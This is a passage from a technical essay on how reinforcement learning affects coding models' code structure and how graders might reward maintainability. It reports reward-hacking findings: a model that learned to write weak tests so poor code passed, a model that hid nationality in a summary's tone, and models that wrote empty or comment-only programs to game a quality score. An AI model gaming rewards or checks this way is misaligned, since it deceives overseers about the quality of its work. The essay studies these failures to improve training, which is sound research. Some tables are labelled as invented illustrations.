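|---|---|---|
| Lost | Large improvement | Little improvement |
| Kept but unused | Large improvement | Large improvement |
| Never strong | Little improvement | Little improvement |

The available experiments test only finished models, so they don't show how skilled the models were before reinforcement learning. A good response shows that the model still has the skill, though it may once have had more of it. A poor response could mean either that training destroyed the skill or that the model never had it.

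The wording of the request also matters, because a model could be good at carrying out a change but bad at thinking of it. An agent asked to "make this easier to maintain" has to notice the five copies and decide what to do about them. It doesn't have to do either if the request is "Move the encoding check into one function and call it everywhere."

### How far reinforcement learning moves a model

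Models can lose old skills when they train on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget after reinforcement learning and after SFT. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, trying dozens of settings for each method. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks, including HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems.

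With reinforcement learning, the model improved at the new task while its scores on the old tasks stayed nearly the same. With supervised fine-tuning, it made similar gains but got worse at the old tasks. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in the old tasks' scores.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended mainly on how far the model had moved from its original behaviour on the new task, as measured by KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so training mostly changes how often it does things it could already do. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can pull it towards examples it would almost never have written. When they used SFT on data from a model trained with reinforcement learning, it was about as good as reinforcement learning at teaching the new task without forgetting.

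For coding agents, this suggests that any loss of habits learned from human code may come partly from the earlier supervised fine-tuning stage. Fine-tuning a model on millions of machine-written solutions could weaken those habits more than the reinforcement learning that follows.

But low KL divergence doesn't guarantee that a particular habit survives. Take the model from the earlier example, which passes half the time and builds a shared parser in 12.5% of its attempts. The calculations below compare two changes to it, each with everything else kept in proportion:

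```
Pass rate rises from 50% to 90%:
0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

Shared parsers fall from 12.5% to 1.25% of attempts:
0.125 × ln(0.125/0.0125) + 0.875 × ln(0.875/0.9875) ≈ 0.18
```

Learning to pass more often moves the model nearly three times as far from its starting point as almost entirely giving up shared parsers does. A model could therefore stay fairly close to that starting point and still abandon a good practice it had used only occasionally.

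In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the parameters of public models, the numbers that training adjusts, before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters were effectively unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left only 6% to 15% unchanged. These figures alone don't establish that a model keeps most of what it learned from human code.

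However, Shenfeld and colleagues found that rounding had kept the parameters unchanged in their own experiments. Developers often store parameters in a format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The next value it can represent after 1 is about 1.008, so if training adds 0.001 to a parameter of 1, the result rounds back to 1. When the team repeated the training in a more precise format, nearly all parameters changed and the models performed just as well.

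The size of the parameter changes is also a poor measure of how much a model has forgotten. In a small image-recognition experiment, it explained 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for KL divergence.

Training can also nearly eliminate a specific habit. In the study by Yao and colleagues, a model trained only to pass tests almost stopped writing secure database queries. That result doesn't show whether the model could still write them if asked.

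### New abilities or a narrower range

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. They measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts passes. The trained models did better than the models they had started from when each had one attempt, but the original models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when each had tens or hundreds of attempts.

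They concluded that the training made correct solutions more likely but added no new kinds of reasoning, and that it reduced the range of problems a model could solve. If the same is true of program design, reinforcement learning would not teach a model an architecture it couldn't already produce, and it might make some rare designs rarer.

The same arithmetic shows how a skill can become so rare that it is effectively lost. If a model builds a shared parser in 1% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts will include one is 92%. If training cuts the rate to 0.01%, the chance falls to 2.5%. The model could still produce the design, but few users would ever see it.

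In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) found that much of the evidence for a narrower range was weaker than it looked. One problem was the limit on answer length, which can create, hide or reverse an apparent crossover. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one original model ran out of space in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for a trained version. Among nine public models tested at common limits, only one narrowly met the statistical standard for a real crossover, and it failed after a correction for multiple comparisons.

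Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters did fall behind their original model on 1,060 new mathematics problems when each model had more space and many attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss.

The real losses came from a small minority of problems. For example, the original model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. On 2% to 3% of the problems that the original models could sometimes solve, the trained models kept giving the same wrong answer. They still failed on most of these problems when Yang gave them up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from.

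This looks more like a lost skill than an unused one, since even a strong hint rarely restored it. But the losses were confined to particular problems, and the training improved average performance on hard ones. If programming works the same way, a model might lose the ability to design code well on a few kinds of task while improving on others, so the loss might not show up in an average.

There is less evidence about code. *LUMOS* (2026) compared models after SFT and after reinforcement learning on two sets of short Python problems and found no consistent advantage for either. OLMo 2 7B solved 42.0% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt after SFT and 40.6% after reinforcement learning. SFT tended to do better on HumanEval as the number of attempts increased.

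None of these studies measured abstraction. Their programming benchmarks mostly require a single function or a short program and test only whether it works. A model could stop sharing code between files without lowering its score on any of them.

### Asking for better structure

Refactoring means changing the structure of code without changing what it does, so a refactoring request tests design skill fairly directly. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had an agent that used Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, refactor 24,620 human-written programs from programming contests twice each.

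In one run, the agent had only a general instruction to find and fix maintainability problems. In the other, it could also call an analysis tool that listed specific problems, such as an overlong function, and their locations. The agent could run the tool again after each edit. These are some of the changes it made, as shares of all the refactoring operations detected:

| Change | Java, general request | Java, specific reports | Python, general request | Python, specific reports |
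|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming a variable | 41% | 16% | 57% | 36% |
| Moving code into a new function | 6% | 45% | 5% | 24% |

In the search tool, renaming `x` to `path` would make the encoding check easier to read but leave all five copies in place. If the agent moved the check into a function and replaced all five copies with calls to it, there would be only one copy to maintain.

The percentages exaggerate the change somewhat, because the agent made far fewer edits in total when it had the reports. In Java, the number of times it moved code into a new function roughly tripled, from about 11,100 to 34,900, while the share rose sevenfold.

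The reports also helped the model fix duplication. Only the run with reports fixed a duplication problem in 955 Java programs, while only the run without them did so in 148. Hagatulah and colleagues conclude that the model could make structural changes, but that this ability stayed "latent" without concrete targets. For this kind of change, their results fit much better with the idea that the model wasn't using the skill than that it had lost it.

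The agent was less successful at designing how its new functions connected. In the Java programs, the number of functions with too many arguments rose from 1,080 to 4,825. These functions are harder to call correctly, and a better design might have grouped related values into one object. The refactored programs also failed their tests more often when the agent had the reports, and in Java the share that passed fell from 77.2% to 68.6%. The agent couldn't see the tests in either run.

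The experiment combined specific targets with repeated feedback, so it cannot separate their effects. It also used single-file programs that nobody would normally maintain, and it didn't test the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The same analysis tool supplied both the guidance and the main measure of quality. CodeScene sells the tool, and one of the three authors works there.

Independent measures support a more cautious conclusion. Kadam tested four models and found that a general instruction to write good code increased maintainability warnings in every model's first attempt, but barely changed complexity or a judge model's ratings. Repeated feedback from an analysis tool removed more than 60% of the warnings, but the judge rated the resulting code lower than code chosen from about four ordinary attempts. An agent can therefore fix what a tool reports without improving the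 code overall.

Prompts can still have a large effect without an analysis tool. The anti-slop prompt in SlopCodeBench had a large effect on erosion, but it named particular faults, so the model had less to work out.

### Choosing what to refactor

In a large project, an agent has to decide which abstraction the code needs and then apply it across many files. *CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 100 large refactorings that developers made in open-source projects, each changing 92 files on average.

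In one such change, developers replaced a general helper for reading an application's stored data with separate functions for different kinds of data. The benchmark checks whether calls to the old helper have gone and whether suitable new ones have appeared. The new functions don't need the same names as the developers' versions. An agent's score on each task is:

```
score = (1 if the tests show no major new failures, otherwise 0)
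        × share of structural checks satisfied
```

A patch that satisfies 60 of 80 checks scores 75% if the program still works and zero if it doesn't.

For each task, the agents received either a detailed description of the refactoring, averaging 1,921 characters, or a hint about the area to improve, averaging 38 characters. With the hint, they could start editing immediately or write a plan first. In another version, they wrote several plans, and a judge that was shown what the developers had done picked the plan closest to it.

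| Model | Detailed description | Hint only | Hint, then a plan | Hint, then the closest of several plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 34.4% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1% | 6.2% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.5% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 10.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

With a detailed description, GPT-5.2 could carry out most of these refactorings, so it had much of the skill needed to restructure a large codebase. With only a hint, it rarely made the change that the developers had chosen, and its patches satisfied only 10.6% of the structural checks. Broken code doesn't explain the low score, since 87% of the patches passed the test requirement.

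Thillen and colleagues looked at a sample of patches and found that some agents had focused on an obvious detail, such as a misspelled class name, and ignored the wider problem. Others had added a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of import statements. Such a layer keeps the program working with far fewer edits, but it leaves the old structure in place and adds more code to maintain.

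A model given only a hint may score low despite good judgement, because there may be several good ways to improve the same part of a project and the checks reward the one its developers chose. Other human programmers might also have chosen differently, but the study didn't give them the hints. Planning seemed to help GPT-5.2, but with only 100 tasks the size of the gain is uncertain, and MiniMax M2.7 did worse with a plan. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study.

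Qwen3 Coder 30B, the same model that Hagatulah and colleagues used, could often split up a long function in a single file when a tool pointed to the problem, but it scored only 10.7% on large refactorings even with detailed instructions. On those tasks, it satisfied 36% of the structural checks and met the test requirement 30% of the time. The model may therefore have an unused skill at small refactorings but be weak at large ones. It could have been better at large refactorings before reinforcement learning, but neither study tested an earlier checkpoint.

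Running CodeTaste on one model before and after pass-or-fail training would help show whether habits learned from human code survive. If the score with detailed instructions fell, the model would have become worse at carrying out refactorings. If that score held steady but the score with hints fell, the model would have become less likely to choose the refactorings that developers choose.

### What models learn from human code

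Models may never have learned a strong habit of good design, because human code contains plenty of duplication and shortcuts. The developers in CodeTaste were cleaning up unwanted patterns that had spread across dozens of files. Hagatulah and colleagues note that developers refactor infrequently and often leave design problems alone to avoid breaking something. In one survey they cite, only 26% of developers used tools to track technical debt, the extra future work that poor design creates.

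A model that copies and pastes code after reinforcement learning may therefore just be repeating a common human habit, which it would keep if the training preserved everything it had learned from human code.

According to studies that Hagatulah and colleagues review, agents favour small edits such as renaming, while human refactoring includes more structural changes. But agents often refactor because someone asked them to tidy up, whereas people may wait until a design problem gets in their way. Those circumstances, rather than what the agents have learned, could explain some of the difference.

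### Maintainability in more capable models

Kadam compared thirteen current models and found that the most capable ones wrote the best-structured code. They should have written the worst if laboratories make models more capable largely through more pass-or-fail training and that training steadily erodes structure.

Models that solved more problems from programming contests had fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines of code (a correlation of −0.96) and higher ratings from a judge model (0.90). The contests took place after July 1, 2026, so the models are unlikely to have seen the problems during training. Most of this code came from short tasks, but Kadam found lower structural erosion in stronger models on longer tasks.

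Maintainability rose strongly with model capability, but code efficiency was only weakly correlated with it, at 0.22 and 0.15 on two benchmarks. Ordinary tests usually don't reward either quality. Tidy code may still help models pass tests more than fast code does, or developers may have put more effort into training models to write tidy code.

These results strengthen the case against a simple trade-off between passing tests and good structure. But the models still differ in size, data and undisclosed rewards, and some of those rewards may have covered code quality directly. Xiaomi, for example, made one of the thirteen models and has used its quality grader in the full training of two models.

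A more capable model could also have lost some of its design skill and still write better code than a weaker one. Among the four models that Kadam tested in most depth, Claude Opus 5.5 had 21.4 maintainability warnings per thousand lines, and the weakest model had 29.2. The starting figures in this table are invented:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.0 | 21.4 |
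| Weakest model | 29.2 | 29.2 |

Here reinforcement learning made the stronger model's code worse and left the weaker model's code unchanged, but a comparison of the finished models would show maintainability rising with capability. If Claude Opus 5.5 had instead scored 27.0 before reinforcement learning, the same final scores would mean that the training had improved its code.

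## Whether a grader can reward future maintainability within one task

The reward for a coding task normally arrives as soon as the tests have run. At that point nobody has asked the search tool to handle JavaScript, so the shared parser has saved no work. To reward the parser then, a developer can have a grader estimate how useful the design will be later. The alternative is to continue training through the later requests and measure how much work the parser saves.

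### Approval in place of later outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a method of rewarding predicted usefulness, though for a different purpose. They wanted to stop models from learning multi-step reward hacks, in which an early action sets up a trick that earns an undeserved reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits early actions for rewards that arrive afterwards. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes that credit and substitutes an overseer's opinion:

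```
Ordinary training:  reward for this step + rewards from later steps
MONA:               reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step
```

The overseer bases approval of a step on how useful they expect it to be for the rest of the work. The model can therefore learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that was graded on those tests. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, which gave the test-writing step no credit for later success, the measured reward was lower but the code was better.

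A per-task reward for coding agents already has half of this design, because if a whole task counts as one step, nothing that happens in later tasks affects training. It still lacks the approval, which could come from a reviewer who reads the first version of the search tool and considers what the project is likely to need.

Suppose the shared parser takes one hour longer to write than the hard-coded version and saves four hours if someone asks for a second language. It is worth building if the chance of such a request is above 25%. A reviewer who puts the chance at 60% expects a net saving of 0.6 × 4 − 1 = 1.4 hours, and might add 0.3 to the shared parser's reward. This raises the mean reward to 4.3/8 ≈ 0.54 in the earlier group of eight attempts, which had three hard-coded passes, one shared-parser pass and four failures. Each hard-coded pass then has an advantage of about 0.46, compared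 with about 0.76 for the shared-parser pass.

A small amount of approval can have a large effect. With a KL penalty of strength b, the extra 0.3 multiplies the ratio of shared-parser to hard-coded solutions by exp(0.3/b). For b = 0.1 this is about 20, which turns a 3-to-1 lead for hard-coding into one of nearly 7 to 1 for the shared parser. The same factor applies when the reviewer is wrong, so a mild bias towards interfaces could fill small programs with unnecessary ones.

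Farquhar and colleagues require that the approval not depend on the observed consequences of the agent's action. They tested this with a model that summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then used its summaries to decide on the loans. In their invented data, nationality predicted the right decision. When they based the approval on the decisions a frozen model made from the summaries, the trained model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone.

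A reviewer could respect this restriction and still take future changes into account. When a training task comes from an old repository, the developers' next changes are on record, and the agent's patch did not cause them. The reviewer could therefore credit a design that suits those changes. Because the agent would not see them, over many tasks it could learn only which kinds of extension tend to follow which kinds of request, which is much of what an experienced programmer knows.

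But MONA doesn't prevent tricks that fit within one step. An agent could win approval with an interface that looks general but works only for Python, or with a comment promising easy support for other languages. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and a repository task with hundreds of turns is a very large step. They also say current systems probably don't need MONA. The more important question here is whether any grader can predict future maintainability well enough.

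### What happens when models optimise a quality score

The crudest failure occurs when quality is the whole reward. In early experiments by Yao and colleagues, a model rewarded only for code without detected faults learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. They later trained models of three sizes on quality alone, with the type checker as the grader, and tested them on the same 519 programming problems as their other models:

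| Model size | Correct before training | Correct after quality-only training | Free of type-checker faults after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.7% | 4.4% | 99.8% |
| 3B | 49.9% | 46.6% | 93.8% |
| 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% | 94.4% |

The smallest model wrote 518 programs without a detected fault, but only 23 of them were correct. The larger models lost little correctness. Kadam concludes from a literature review that quality-only rewards lead to degenerate code, but based on these figures, whether that happens seems to depend on the model as well as the reward.

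Adding a test score to the quality score helps, but it matters how the two are combined. Yao and colleagues average them. With equal weights, an empty program that runs without errors could earn 0.5 for having no faults, and a fully correct program with one missing type annotation would earn the same. Xiaomi's GAGAR method avoids this by comparing quality only among patches that pass the tests, so an agent can game the quality score only with working code.

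Gaming is harder to spot when the programs work. Kadam's equal-budget experiments show something like it without any training. In the analyzer loop, a model wrote a program, received up to three findings from analysis tools, and revised the code. The loop kept a revision if it passed the public tests and reduced the number of findings. The alternative method drew four independent attempts and used the same kind of findings to choose the best one that passed the public tests. Both methods used up to four model calls per task.

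| Model | Warnings per 1,000 lines: best of four | Warnings per 1,000 lines: analyzer loop | Judge's rating: best of four | Judge's rating: analyzer loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.8 | 11.3 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19.2 | 10.2 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 20.7 | 10.8 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

The loop roughly halved the warnings, but the judge rated the chosen attempts higher for readability and maintainability, on a scale of 1 to 5, for every model. A judge from another company agreed for three of the four models. The two human raters found no clear difference.

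Across 440 programs, Kadam's own ratings fell as the number of warnings rose, with a correlation of −0.81. The count was a reasonable guide for choosing among complete programs, but a worse one when the model edited its code specifically to lower it. This editing loop did no general harm, since the judge rated its code above a single ordinary attempt for three of the models. Reinforcement learning does not have to behave like the loop. When Kadam trained the two Gemma models on tests and warnings together, the judge rated their code about as highly as the chosen attempts, or higher.

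These ratings also don't measure how easy the programs would be to extend, because nobody extended them. If complexity and similar metrics poorly predict which code will cause later failures, as Patel and colleagues found, a model could earn a high reward for lowering them and leave the next change just as difficult. A grader that reads the code could look for more relevant problems, such as a function that silently treats unknown files as Python.

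*The Verification Horizon* describes the choice of grader as a three-way trade-off. Unit tests are inexpensive to run and fairly hard to game, but they check little of what users want. Expert reviewers understand much more of it but cannot review millions of attempts. Judge models are also inexpensive to run and can follow broad instructions, but a model in training may learn to exploit them. The Qwen Team concludes that developers must keep improving the grader as the coding model improves. This is especially hard for maintainability, because evidence that the grader was wrong may take months to appear.

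### Small patches and new structure

The criteria that Dong and colleagues published for GAGAR show what a current quality grader looks for. It scores each passing patch from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Signs of higher quality | Signs of lower quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 30% | Fixes the root cause | Works around the symptom |
| Precision | 25% | Changes the right places, covers the full behaviour | Scattered special cases, redundant fallbacks |
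| Minimality | 20% | Makes only necessary edits | Unrelated refactoring, redundant helpers |
| Side effects | 15% | Keeps surrounding behaviour and interfaces stable | Unrelated changes in behaviour |
| Consistency | 10% | Reuses existing abstractions, follows conventions | One-off mechanisms, inconsistent style |

The criteria reward an agent for using an abstraction that already exists. They are less encouraging about creating one. Suppose this grader compares two first versions of the search tool and gives them these invented scores:

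| Patch | Approach | Precision | Minimality | Side effects | Consistency | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded Python | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.35 |
| Shared parser | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4.50 |

The shared parser has the higher weighted score but ranks below the hard-coded version, because a patch needs at least 4 on every criterion to reach the top tier. The shared parser's 3 for minimality puts it in the middle tier with a factor of 0.85, while the hard-coded version keeps a factor of 1. Training would therefore reinforce each hard-coded attempt about 18% more strongly. If the grader gave the shared parser a 4 for minimality, it would rank first with a factor of 1, and the hard-coded version would drop to 0.9. The ranking depends on whether the grader treats an interface as necessary before anyone has requested a second language.

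A grader like this may discourage agents from creating new structure. This is an inference from the criteria, since Dong and colleagues did not count how often their models created shared functions. It fits their stated aim of "precise, minimally invasive implementations" and their finding that quality improved most clearly in precision, minimality and side effects.

One objection is that needless abstraction is also a defect. In the earlier example, hard-coding is the better choice if the chance of needing a second language is below 25%. A maintainer who asked for a small bug fix would usually be right to reject a patch that also reorganised the module. The criteria also penalise bad structure. For example, checks for Python scattered through the search tool could count as special cases and lower the score for precision.

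This reply works less well when a codebase deteriorates gradually. When Claude Opus 4.7 built up its 240-line `main()` function in SlopCodeBench, adding one more pair of repeated branches was probably the smallest patch at most checkpoints. A grader that favours small changes could approve every patch, even though together they produce that function.

Developers could reduce the conflict by including training tasks that explicitly ask for refactoring. The grader could then count refactoring as necessary work in those tasks and keep penalising it elsewhere. This would teach agents to refactor when asked, but not necessarily to notice when code needs it.

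### Scoring a chain of changes

Training on a chain of dependent changes gives code structure more chances to affect the reward. In *WEAVE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 3,200 training tasks from groups of related pull requests. They linked pull requests that changed the same specific parts of a project, such as functions or settings, and gave more weight to parts that developers rarely touched. For each group, they removed all the changes from the repository and combined their descriptions into one request, which the agent had to complete in a single patch.

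A chain makes it harder to decide how much credit each part deserves. The *WEAVE* score limits the credit for a change to that of its least complete prerequisite. Suppose the search tool needs three changes, each depending on the one before, with ten tests for each:

| Change | Tests passed | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Load rules from a file | 5 of 10 | 0.5 |
| Add rules for JavaScript | 10 of 10 | 0.5 |
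| Add patterns that match code structure | 8 of 10 | 0.5 |

The agent has passed 77% of the tests but scores 0.5, because both later changes depend on rule loading that only half works. The reward combines this score with the share of tests passed, a bonus for completing the whole task, and a penalty for breaking existing behaviour.

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models with this reward, starting from SFT checkpoints. Training raised the share of the 300 benchmark tasks that the models completed by 3.7 and 4.3 percentage points. Rewarding only the share of tests passed added 1.7 points for each model, and a pass-or-fail reward added at most 0.7. The small gain from pass-or-fail training is unsurprising on long tasks, because many groups of attempts will contain no successes. If a model completes 5% of the tasks, all eight attempts in a group will fail about 66% of the time, and such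 a group provides no training signal for GRPO.

The advantage of the dependency-aware reward may be smaller than it looks. That run also introduced more complex groups of changes in stages, which alone added about one point. The links are also uncertain. Of the 50 the method ranked highest in a test on 30 repositories, only 19 matched dependencies that expert annotators had confirmed. A false link can cap the credit for a change because of a fault in unrelated code.

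These chains also don't test how the agent decides whether to build for needs nobody has stated, because it reads about every change before it starts. For example, it can design the search tool for JavaScript because the request mentions JavaScript. Good structure may still help it finish the work.

Training would have to reveal the requests one at a time and carry the agent's own files forward to reward that decision. Orlanski and colleagues note that many multi-step benchmarks restart each step from clean code or score the steps separately, which removes the accumulated effects of earlier choices. Keeping those effects makes credit assignment harder, because a failure in the fourth change could come from the design in the first, a bug from the third or an ordinary mistake in the fourth.

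Suppose an agent completes the second step 70% of the time when it starts from the shared parser and 60% of the time when it starts from hard-coded Python. If the grader compares one continuation from each version, the reward would favour the shared parser in 28% of comparisons and the hard-coded Python, which is the worse design, in 18%. In the other 54%, both attempts would succeed or both would fail.

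Running more continuations reduces the noise but takes a lot of compute. Eight continuations from each of eight first versions would add 64 rollouts for the second step alone. At about 47,000 tokens per rollout, the average near the start of Xiaomi's training, that is roughly 3 million tokens for one training task. For comparison, the grader that Dong and colleagues trained took about ten minutes to review a whole group of attempts, compared with 33 minutes for Claude Opus 5.

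A short chain might also reward correctness more than good structure. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, most of the harm from agents' earlier changes came from code that already failed its tests. Agents completed 325 later changes from both starting points, and used only about 3% more tokens on these when they started from their own code. A reward based on such chains would mainly teach agents to leave fewer bugs. That would be useful, but it would teach them little about abstraction unless the chains were long enough for poor structure to cause trouble.

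Rewarding later success also brings back the incentive that MONA removes. If tests the agent wrote at the first step helped grade the second step, it could learn to write weak tests, as the Gemini model did. Independent hidden tests at every step would prevent this, but perhaps not other exploits.

Chains may be more useful for checking a grader than for replacing it. Researchers could take pairs of passing patches for the same task, have separate agents make the next change from each, and see whether the grader had scored the easier-to-extend patch higher. They would need several continuations per patch, because with the success rates above and only one continuation each, even a perfect grader would agree with only 61% of the comparisons that had a winner. But they would need to run this check only once on a sample of tasks, and again when the coding model had changed enough to exploit new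 weaknesses in the grader.
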